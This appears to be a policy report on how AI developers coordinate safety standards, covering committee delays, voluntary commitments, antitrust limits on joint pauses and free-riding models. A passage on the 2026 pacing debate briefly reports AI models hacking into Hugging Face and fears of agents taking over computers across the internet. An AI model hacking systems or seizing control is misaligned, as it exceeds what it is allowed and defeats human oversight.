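| 5 | 81% | 54% |
| 10 | 83% | 36% |
| 20 | 94% | 16% |
| 40 | 98% | 4% |

As the group grows, the lab becomes more likely to be worth building and much less likely to exist.

This result depends heavily on the lab's cost rising with the number of developers. If the total cost were fixed, each developer's share would shrink as the group grew, and a large enough group would almost always build the lab. In AI, the cost of writing a test for dangerous biological knowledge is mostly fixed, so a large group might find the test easier to pay for. A rule that delays every developer's releases by a month burdens each of them separately, so it is more like the lab in the table.

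The proof also assumes that how much one member values the lab is independent of how much the others do, but a frightening incident would probably make every developer value safety tests more. The proof applies only where everyone has to consent, but a government can tax developers to pay for the lab, or require them to use it, without finding out how much each one values it.

### Conflicting interests

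Two developers can fail to find any standard they both accept, while 20 with the same interests could settle on one quickly. Under the "common limits" on pretraining loss that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed, the leading developer would reach the limit first and have to pause while the others caught up. A leader and one close rival might therefore take longer to agree on a limit than 20 evenly matched firms would.

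A new developer affects the talks most when its interests differ in kind from those of the developers already taking part. A duty to withdraw a dangerous model is a nuisance for a company that sells access to its model, but an open-weight developer can't comply once people have downloaded its model. The first open-weight developer to join would therefore change the talks far more than the fifth.

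Research on shared forests offers some evidence that cooperation depends on more than the number of participants. In a 2004 review of studies of people who use and manage forests together, Amy Poteete and Elinor Ostrom found that neither the size of a group nor the differences among its members had a uniform effect on cooperation. Much depended on the rules the group had made for itself. AI companies differ greatly from villagers sharing a forest, but *Governing the Anticommons* adapts Ostrom's framework to bodies that write technical standards, where overuse of a shared resource is less of a danger than too many people being able to block its use.

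### Delay in internet standards

The best measurements of delay come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. Its first meeting, in 1986, had 21 participants, and by 2001 its meetings regularly drew more than 2,000, according to *Delay and de jure standardization* (Simcoe, 2006). Proposals from 1993 that became standards took an average of 490 days, compared with 1,002 days for those from 2001.

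The number of participants may not fully explain the slowdown, because businesses were also taking over from academics and government researchers in those years. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2012) linked the slowdown to conflicts over who would profit from a standard. For example, Microsoft and AOL submitted rival proposals to a committee on instant messaging while they were fighting over the same market.

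Simcoe's 2010 draft of the paper uses 2,601 proposals sent to 249 committees between 1993 and 2003. To measure the commercial stakes, Simcoe calculated each committee's "suit-to-beard ratio", the percentage of organisations on its mailing list that were businesses. This ratio was difficult to interpret because committees with more businesses might also have harder technical problems or slower reviewers.

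Simcoe got round this by also looking at the informational and experimental papers that IETF committees publish. These go through the same process as standards but don't get the organisation's endorsement, so companies have little reason to fight over them. If harder technology or slow reviewers were the whole explanation, both standards and these papers should have taken longer in committees with more businesses.

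Only the standards took longer as business participation rose. Among 1,166 published documents, each extra percentage point of business participation added 7.8 days to a standard, compared with the other documents. Business participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies nearly eight months of extra delay. Alternative versions of the comparison give estimates between 5.4 and 12.3 days per point. The effect was clearest for applications and data transport, where companies were inventing new products, and less clear for routing, where the main standards already existed.

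The IETF requires "rough consensus" rather than unanimity, and a committee's chair decides when well over half of active participants support a proposal. More than a third of the proposals still never became a published document. A lower threshold doesn't prevent long arguments when a lot of money depends on the result.

More participants and harder technical problems probably explain part of the slowdown too. Publication times grew by 49 days a year for standards and by 31 days a year for documents that people had little reason to fight over, so conflict is unlikely to have caused the increase they share. Longer queues, more complicated technology or more people commenting could have caused it, and Simcoe's main comparison doesn't separate these. The comparison adjusts for how many drafts and emails a committee handled but doesn't estimate the effect of adding members.

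In theory, adding participants could either lengthen or shorten the delay. In Simcoe's mathematical model, each member has its own proposal and gains privately if that proposal wins. A member of a two-firm committee has a 50% chance of winning if it holds out for another round, but a member of a 20-firm committee has only a 5% chance, so it has less to gain from waiting. In the model, the wasteful part of the delay disappears when the committee is very large. This seems too optimistic for real committees, where firms form coalitions that may each have a good chance of winning, but it is still a reason to doubt that every extra participant must slow agreement.

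Concessions speed up agreement, but some participants have little to offer. Proposals with academic or non-profit authors took about five months longer than the other documents to become standards. Simcoe suggests that large companies can trade favours across several standards or license patents to each other, while a university usually cares about one or two standards and has nothing to exchange. A new AI developer with a single model may be in much the same position.

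Some of the delay may have been worthwhile. Standards that took longer to agree on later got more citations, which could mean that the arguments improved them. It could equally mean that important standards attract more arguments and more citations.

### Whether to wait for a committee

Without a committee, participants often reach no agreement at all. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compared two ways for firms to settle on a common technical standard. In a committee, they negotiate before anyone makes an irrevocable choice. In a market, one firm commits to a design and hopes the others follow, which fails if two firms commit to different designs at once. In the paper's simple model, the committee was slower but more likely to produce a common standard, and it did better overall even after accounting for the delay. A combination, in which firms negotiate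 but any of them can commit first, did better still.

AI developers could use the mixed approach to agree on an incident form or a test. One developer would publish a version and use it, the others would copy it if they liked it, and formal talks would continue on whatever they still disputed. The approach is less promising for precautions that cost money, because a developer may gain by skipping a safety test that the others run. Firms have more reason to follow a technical standard, since they lose customers if their equipment can't connect to everyone else's.

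When neither side will give way, a committee turns into a war of attrition, in which whoever can wait longest wins. Waiting helps select a good proposal if the firms with the best proposals are also the most patient. But Farrell and Simcoe (2009) found that picking a proposal at random immediately can sometimes be better. Letting a neutral outsider break deadlocks can work better than either approach, even if the outsider doesn't know which proposal is best. A regulator could play this role in AI without the expertise to write the whole standard.

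### The late European AI standards

The European Union's AI Act depends on a committee of this kind. The Act puts duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. A company that follows these standards can presume that it complies with the corresponding parts of the law. (General-purpose models have a separate code of practice.)

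In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver standards on ten AI subjects by the end of April 2025. Their joint AI committee, which has several hundred experts sent by national standards bodies from more than 20 countries, missed the deadline. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted emergency measures that aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026, about 20 months late. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that the standards were still causing problems on 27 November 2026.

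An unrealistic deadline partly explains the delay. European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), but the AI committee had less than two. If it had finished by the end of 2026, it would have taken about three and a half years, missing the AI Act's deadline but still taking much less time than the average European standard.

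The committee also had to start before the law was settled. The EU published the final Act in July 2024, more than a year after the Commission's request and nine months before the deadline. A committee of any size would have had to wait until that July to finish checking its drafts against the Act.

Technical difficulty and conflicting interests are harder to separate. Few settled methods existed for measuring whether an AI system is fair or robust enough. International AI standards already existed, and companies that used them had reason to want Europe to adopt them. But those standards dealt largely with how an organisation manages its own risks, while the Act is about harm to people's health, safety and rights. Fitting the two together was a technical problem, but the result would also determine whose existing procedures counted.

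The emergency measures suggest that the standards bodies thought the number of participants was part of the problem. They assigned small groups of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, and let a standard skip its final vote if it had passed the previous one. This is weak evidence, because a small group also has fewer conflicting interests, and fewer votes would speed up a committee whatever was delaying it. Unlike the IETF, the AI committee produced no set of uncontroversial documents that would help separate the effect of the number of participants from the effect of their conflicting interests.

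The delay also held up the law itself. The EU postponed the main high-risk duties, which were due to apply in August 2026, partly because companies had no standards to follow. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Act is now expected to take full effect in 2028. Companies that preferred no rules to strict ones could therefore gain from a slow committee without openly opposing anything. Even if none of them delayed it on purpose, some members of a committee have little reason to hurry when its rules start only after it finishes.

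In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time for European standards from six years to four, with clearer deadlines. The proposal would also clarify when the Commission can use "common specifications", a back-up for standards that aren't ready. In this role the Commission resembles Farrell and Simcoe's deadlock-breaker, except that it is not neutral about its own laws. The threat of common specifications could work even if the Commission seldom used them, because companies that disliked its likely version would have a reason to agree on their own standard.

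The same proposal would widen participation for smaller firms, which may slow agreement. Simcoe warns that a desire for speed may conflict with open participation and consensus, and thinks this may be why industries have turned to consortia, typically organised by a handful of large firms, such as the one behind Bluetooth. Seven frontier developers could probably write a testing standard faster that way than several hundred delegates could, but they would also be writing it for smaller competitors who had no part in the process.

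## What AI developers have agreed on so far

AI developers have reached several agreements on safety since 2023, though few of the promises require much of a signatory. The table compares the five main agreements. Some of the developers that haven't joined refused to, while others were probably never invited.

| Agreement | Companies that joined | Notable absentees | Main duties | Outside checks |
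|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | 7 in July 2023, 8 more in September, Apple in 2024 | xAI, Mistral, all Chinese developers | Test models before release, protect unreleased weights, publish abilities and limits | None |
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | 4 founders, 6 members by 2025 | xAI, Nvidia, Mistral, all Chinese developers | Share safety research and some information about threats | None that outsiders can see |
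| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | 16 at first, 20 later | Apple, DeepSeek, Alibaba | Publish a safety framework and stop if risks are too high | None, but anyone can see whether a framework exists |
| EU code of practice (2025) | 26 in full and xAI in part, as of August 2025 | Meta, all Chinese developers | Assess and reduce severe risks, report on models and incidents | The AI Office, backed by fines under the AI Act |
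| White House accord (September 2026) | 6 | Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Cohere, all Chinese developers | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | The auditor, but no penalties |

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. Some were fairly specific, such as having outsiders help test models before release and protecting unreleased model weights from theft. Others were vague. For example, almost any research programme could satisfy the promise to prioritise research on AI's risks to society. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than GPT-4 and the other leading models of the time.

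Eight more companies joined that September, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* reports that many of their commitments were similar to the first group's. Doubling the membership therefore doesn't seem to have weakened the terms much. Apple joined in July 2024.

In a 2025 study of compliance, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all 16 companies on the eight promises, using a detailed rubric and what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The seven original signatories averaged about 69% and the eight that joined in September about 45%. Apple scored far lower than either group's average.

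This is the best available comparison of early and late signatories, but it doesn't establish that enlarging the group reduces compliance. The average fell from 69% to 53% because the nine later companies had lower scores, and it would have fallen even if their arrival had no effect on the original seven. The study scored each company only once, so it can't show whether the original seven became less careful after the others joined.

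The later signatories were also different kinds of company. Salesforce sells business software and Scale AI supplied training data, so promises written for the makers of GPT-4 and Claude suited them less well. The scores measure only what companies disclosed about their behaviour. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but a company with excellent security might have good reasons not to describe it in public.

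### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The group was more international than the White House signatories and included Zhipu from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to explain how the company would measure severe risks and what level it would consider intolerable. If a company couldn't keep a model's risks below that level, it promised not to develop or deploy the model.

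As written, this is the strictest promise any large group of developers has made, because it can require a company to stop. But each company chooses its own limit, so after the same dangerous test result, one signatory could stop and another could continue without either breaking the promise.

By METR's count, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework by March 2025, a month after the deadline. These were ten of the 16 original signatories (63%) and two of the four that joined later (50%), Magic and Nvidia. The difference means very little because one more framework from the later group would have raised its share to 75%.

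Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues later graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice of every other company would still have scored only 52%. Most frameworks did not specify which AI abilities would make the company pause development, although doing so was an important part of what the signatories had promised in Seoul.

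Original signatories have also fallen short of their commitments. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish details of its safety tests until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google denied.

Most Chinese developers did not sign the Seoul commitments, but in December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. Zhipu signed both. So even if every developer makes safety commitments, they may not share a standard.

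### The Frontier Model Forum and the European code

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the forum's fund for independent safety research and a 2025 agreement by its members to share information voluntarily. Very few details of how the sharing works are public. A small, private group may well exchange more useful information than 20 companies making public statements, but outsiders can't check whether this one does.

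The European code of practice has the most detailed duties of the five, although it involved by far the most people. Nearly 1,000 took part, but a small team of independent experts wrote the text. They finished in July 2025, about ten weeks late, whereas Europe's committees on high-risk AI were on course to finish about 20 months late. This suggests that a large group can work fairly quickly if its members can comment on a draft but can't block it.

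The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models, who must assess severe risks, send the AI Office a report on each model and usually arrange outside evaluations. xAI signed only this chapter and objected to the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign the code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act.

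Epoch AI found 12 organisations that had trained models using more than 10²⁵ operations. Only five of them (Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) had accepted the safety chapter by August 2025, but those five had trained about two-thirds of the 33 models on Epoch's list. Meta's refusal matters less than it would for a purely voluntary agreement, because the Act still applies to Meta. It has to show in some other way that it complies, and may face more questions from the AI Office.

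### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed a safety pact with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Both articles describe the same meeting, six companies and four measures, so these are almost certainly two names for one document.

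The first measure is internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into systems they shouldn't. An internal team and an independent outside auditor then check that the controls work. An independent committee of the company's board receives their reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems. The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards.

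The document is only two pages long, one of them for signatures, so much depends on how each company interprets it. A company that hired METR for a year and one that hired an accounting firm for a week could both say they had an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, even though Desai's company sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may do them.

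The pact creates no new legal duties, and the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) points out that the text leaves room for future laws.

### Whether more signatories meant weaker promises

Among these agreements, the larger groups did not accept weaker terms. The European code had the most signatories and the strictest duties, while the 2026 accord had only six signatories and no penalties. This does not show that larger groups agree to stricter standards. The code is strict because it is backed by a law that developers had to follow whether or not they signed, and the accord is weak at least partly because Trump opposes regulation.

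Five agreements are too few to separate the effect of group size from the effects of legal backing, the government in charge and the year. The membership figures can also be misleading, because most of the code's 26 full signatories are small companies to which the safety chapter doesn't apply. The code's strictest duties applied to a group about as small as the one that signed the accord.

Terms can also weaken while the number of participants stays the same. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the final version allowed 30 days for this voluntary review, down from 90 in an earlier version. Politico called this a victory for the industry. A few powerful companies may be better than many small ones at getting a government to soften its terms, because they have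 fewer differences to settle before they lobby.

It would be more informative to compare one agreement's text and its original members' compliance before and after each new company joined. The White House commitments come closest to allowing this comparison, since their terms stayed similar while membership more than doubled. Growth didn't weaken the promises in this one case, but they had been easy to accept from the start.

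### The 2026 attempt to slow AI development

None of the five agreements limits how fast developers may improve their models. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a more cautious appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta. They warned that their companies might soon automate AI research and lose the ability to understand or control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone, so the signatories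 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow down together.

The statement didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, which helps explain why so many people could sign it. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, would rather the companies designed the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in. The 1,200 signatures are good evidence of worry inside the companies but much weaker evidence that they could agree on a particular limit. The signatories signed as individuals, so they didn't commit their employers to anything.

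In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further, arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's models had just hacked into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of AI agents could take over computers across the whole internet. In 2023 he was sceptical of calls for a slowdown, but he now thinks an extra year or two would be worth having because today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn from them how alignment goes wrong.

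He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators, so that others can verify its promises.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Each step needs agreement from more parties than the one before. A company can take the first step alone, and Anthropic did so immediately. Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow, and within about two months both companies had announced arrangements with outside evaluators. The second step has so far produced the accord, which includes no speed limit. This fits the claim that agreement is harder with more parties, but the first step is also much less burdensome, since a developer can let evaluators in without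 delaying any release.

For the third step, Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. A substantial slowdown or pause in all AI development would be the hardest. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, considers the necessary cooperation "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

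Governments have so far made mostly general statements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), issued on 10 November, acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

The companies don't agree on who should be able to stop a release, either. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the published positions of five of them in November. Anthropic wants a new agency with the power to block dangerous models. OpenAI wants to build up CAISI, the US government's testing centre, but doesn't address whether it should have that power. Google would let developers certify their own models to a new body, funded by the industry and supervised by the government. In 2023, Microsoft proposed government licences for the most capable models.

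Meta rejects all reviews before release and warns that delaying a model "even by a month" could make the US lose its lead. It would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. When positions differ this much, five companies could find it as hard to agree as a much larger group.

### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been discussing a standards body of their own. In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body modelled on FINRA, which the US brokerage industry funds to regulate its members. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that the essay prompted the talks. The talks began before Amodei published his plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

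Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted the federal government to oversee their planned standards authority for frontier AI. That plan stalled because a draft executive order didn't get enough support within the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). By late September, the companies had decided to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

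The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Certification would fill the largest gap in the White House accord, which requires an auditor but doesn't specify who qualifies as one. But the companies hadn't said how the authority would enforce its standards. Without federal backing, it might be able to do little more than expel members, a penalty that wouldn't apply to developers that never joined.

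Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly advised Trump against the idea. It is unclear how much his advice contributed to the federal version's failure, since the president was already sceptical of regulation. Meta did sign the White House accord a few days after the authority's launch plans became public.

This case comes closest so far to showing that wider membership weakens a standard. Three companies planned an authority with its own tests and certified auditors, while a group of six that included Meta signed a one-page accord of general principles. But the accord came from a White House that wanted self-regulation, not from diluting the authority's rules, and it might have been just as weak with three signatories. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it "a start", though they surely disagree about what should come next.

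Smaller developers have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, responded to Amodei's essay by warning that a few powerful companies from one country would set the standards and limit the pace of development for everyone. Huamani and Chan report that he objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules while protected by an antitrust waiver.

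Cohere competes with these companies and has an obvious interest in saying so, but its argument doesn't depend on their having bad intentions. Suppose the authority requires a set of tests that costs $5 million per model. That would be 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, and 10% for one that brings in $50 million. The large companies might choose those tests only because they work, and still make it much harder for smaller ones to compete.

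The authority could exempt developers whose models are well behind the frontier, which might spare Cohere the cost. The exemption would help less if business customers came to expect the authority's certificate from every supplier. Giving smaller companies a vote would address the objection more directly but might slow agreement.

### Why an agreement to pause may be illegal

Amodei acknowledges that some ways of coordinating a slowdown raise legal difficulties. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the reasons for them.

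Agreements to limit output usually fall into this second group. If oil companies agree to pump less oil, for example, customers pay higher prices. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that developers that agree to stop building or releasing models would also be limiting supply. A court might therefore never consider whether the pause made anyone safer.

The antitrust risk of a joint pause depends on how the developers arrange it. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous abilities and notifies the other developers. They then pause work on similar models until they have investigated the danger and put safeguards in place. Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assessed the antitrust risk of each.

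| Version | Who decides on a pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | The developers, through a contract with one another | High, because it may be illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | An auditor with a separate contract with each developer | Uncertain, but easier to defend |
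| Legal requirement | The government | None for obeying the law |

Without a law, the legally safest arrangement for pausing is also the least useful, because no developer can count on the others to pause. A developer would be much more willing to join if its rivals had made a firm commitment, inspectors could verify it and breaking it carried a penalty. But each of those features would help a plaintiff prove that the developers had an agreement. Having each developer sign a separate contract with an auditor doesn't fully solve this, because one developer's failed test would still stop another from releasing its model.

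Even under the rule of reason, safety may not be an acceptable defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court heard a case against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. The association argued that engineers who competed on price would do unsafe work. The court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for the public. AI developers could reply that a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought their products, so the market wouldn't protect them. This seems a better argument than the engineers', but a company's lawyers couldn't be sure that a court would accept it.

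### Sharing safety information

Sharing safety information is generally much less risky. If OpenAI tells Anthropic how someone got around its safeguards, both can fix the problem and neither has to sell less. In 2025 the two companies ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. They tested only models that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests this may be because they feared that sharing unreleased models would attract regulators' attention.

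The line between sharing information and limiting output isn't always clear. News that a rival's next model has failed a biological-weapons test is useful safety information, but competitors can also infer from it that the model will probably be late. A developer could respond by delaying its own release to do more testing, or by raising its prices. Companies can reduce this risk by sending such results to an independent body that warns others of the danger without naming the model or its release date.

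US law already protects some cooperation of this kind. A 2015 law exempts sharing information about cyber threats from antitrust law, though how much AI safety research this covers is uncertain. Another law applies the rule of reason to joint research and limits damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. This second law could therefore help developers build a shared test, but not agree to stop when a model fails it.

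The same law offers some protection to organisations that write technical standards, if their procedures are open and balance the interests of those affected. The Standards Authority might qualify, but probably not if three large companies wrote its rules in private. If it did qualify, the protection would cover the authority but not its member companies. Admitting developers such as Cohere could therefore strengthen the authority's legal position, though its members would have more disagreements to settle.

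### The lawsuit and the case for an exemption

On 18 September 2026, less than a week after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press.

The subscribers will need to show that there was an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that it isn't enough for competitors to behave in similar ways. Chief executives who call for the same thing in public may have reached the same opinion independently. The private talks about a standards body give the subscribers more evidence, but companies can agree on how to test models without agreeing to build them more slowly. Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because it may take years to defend and a losing company could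 owe three times the damages.

Supporters of an antitrust exemption argue that fear of liability prevents cooperation that courts would eventually have allowed. Amodei has asked the government to support coordination, including through a narrow waiver. Altman says OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption to work on safety. Both can be right, because a company can improve its own tests or admit evaluators without its rivals' consent but needs that consent to arrange a joint pause.

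The case against an exemption is that developers could use safety as an excuse to protect their profits. A pause would benefit a company whose model was already the best on the market and prevent smaller rivals from catching up. Felstead wants clearer protection for safety work but opposes a general exemption, partly because the AI industry is already concentrated. He suggests that Congress could permit limits on output only if they respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are subject to outside review.

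Regulators could act sooner than Congress. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and in 2026 they opened an inquiry into whether to replace them. New guidelines could explain which safety agreements the agencies would judge by the rule of reason. A company could also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance. Neither step would fully protect the company, because customers and state attorneys general could still sue.

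Under the old guidelines, a larger number of developers would have made it legally easier for some of them to cooperate. Regulators generally did not challenge a joint research project if at least three comparable, independent efforts remained outside it. With seven equally capable frontier developers, four, but not five, could have worked together under this rule. With 20, as many as 17 could have. However, the rule never covered agreements to limit output, and a pause works badly if even three capable developers stay outside it.

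The simplest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when a model passes a specified danger level. Companies that obeyed it wouldn't be conspiring, so they wouldn't need an exemption. The law would also apply to developers such as Meta that might never agree to a pause, and it would make the government responsible for deciding when a pause was necessary.

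## Why a standard is harder to keep as more developers join

Developers can stop following a lawful agreement they have all signed, because each decides again with every release whether to keep to it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why members of a large group often won't pay for something they all want. Suppose a month of extra testing costs a developer $10 million and saves the industry $40 million, because a scandal at one company would frighten every company's customers. With two equal developers, each gets $20 million of the benefit from its own testing, so it tests even if the other doesn't. With five, each gets only $8 million, so it would rather skip the testing, although this leaves the industry $30 million worse off. Benefiting from others' precautions without paying for one's own is called free riding.

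The size of each developer matters as well as the number of developers. A developer with half the market would get $20 million of the benefit whether it had one rival or nineteen. Olson noticed that large members of a group therefore tend to pay for benefits that the small members share.

### When keeping the standard pays

Free riding is less attractive if other developers can respond to it. Suppose n equal developers share a market worth $100 million a month in profit, and all of them take a costly precaution. A developer that drops the precaution can release sooner and charge less, so it takes the whole market. A month later the others find out and drop the precaution too, and competition then permanently eliminates everyone's profit.

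With five developers, a cheat gets $100 million once instead of $20 million every month. Which is worth more depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a developer values next month's profit relative to this month's. An income of $20 million a month is worth 20 + 20δ + 20δ² + ..., which adds up to 20/(1 − δ). This is at least 100 if δ is at least 0.8. For n developers, keeping the standard pays if

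(1/n) × 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two developers need a discount factor of at least 0.5, five need 0.8 and twenty need 0.95. Economists use the same reasoning to explain when firms can keep prices high without a formal agreement. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, lists the number of competitors first among the relevant factors.

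The discount factor depends on the chance that the competition will end, as well as on impatience. If there is a 10% chance each month that one developer will pull so far ahead that the others' future profits disappear, the discount factor can't be above 0.9, and at most ten developers can keep the standard. A known end date would be worse, because nobody would have a reason to keep the standard in the final month. Developers would then lose nothing by breaking it the month before, and so on back to the start.

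If the others take T months to notice, the cheat collects the whole market's profit for T months, and the condition becomes δ ≥ (1 − 1/n)^(1/T).

| Developers | Discount factor needed if cheating goes unnoticed for 1 month | 4 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.996 |

If cheating among five developers takes four months to notice instead of one, a standard is about as hard to keep as it would be among 18 developers with cheating noticed in one month. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same delay reduces the maximum number of developers that can keep a standard from ten to two.

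A growing industry can weaken monitoring, which makes coordination harder. Suppose one team of evaluators visits a different developer each month. With n developers, one that cheats just after a visit has n months before the next. If the monthly discount factor is 0.95, as many as twenty developers could keep the standard if cheating were always caught within a month, but no more than four could with a single team of evaluators.

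Rivals wouldn't need an evaluator to notice that they were losing customers, but they wouldn't know whether the other developer had skipped its tests or built a better model. If they abandon the standard whenever they lose customers, it will collapse even when the other developer followed it, but waiting for proof gives a developer that cheats more time before they respond.

### How much depends on the assumptions

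This result depends mostly on the assumption that a developer that cheats takes the whole market. More generally, let g be the extra profit from a month of cheating and h the monthly loss once the standard collapses, both as multiples of the developer's normal monthly profit. Keeping the standard pays if δ is at least g/(g + h). In the original example, g is n − 1 and h is 1.

If cheating attracts only 10% of each rival's customers, the discount factor must be at least 0.09 with two developers, 0.29 with five and 0.66 with twenty. The requirement still rises with the number of developers, but even twenty fairly impatient ones could keep the standard. If cheating merely saves a developer an amount equal to half its normal profit, the required discount factor is 0.33 however many developers there are. Business customers who have built their software around one model can't all switch in a month,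 so the original formula probably exaggerates the problem for most AI products. The formula fits better when being first brings a lasting lead.

The developers also have equal shares in the example. In the whole-market version, a developer with share s needs a discount factor of at least 1 − s, so a newcomer with 2% of the market needs at least 0.98 even if it has only three rivals. One small newcomer could therefore threaten a standard more than several large ones.

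The punishment is another weakness, because developers must respond to one unsafe rival by becoming unsafe themselves. If they want to avoid a catastrophe, they may not carry out the threat, and a developer considering cheating may guess that they won't. A fine or a lost contract would be a better punishment because it affects only the cheat. Even if the threat is credible, meeting the condition means only that developers could keep the standard. They will all drop it if each expects the others to.

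### A race with a finishing line

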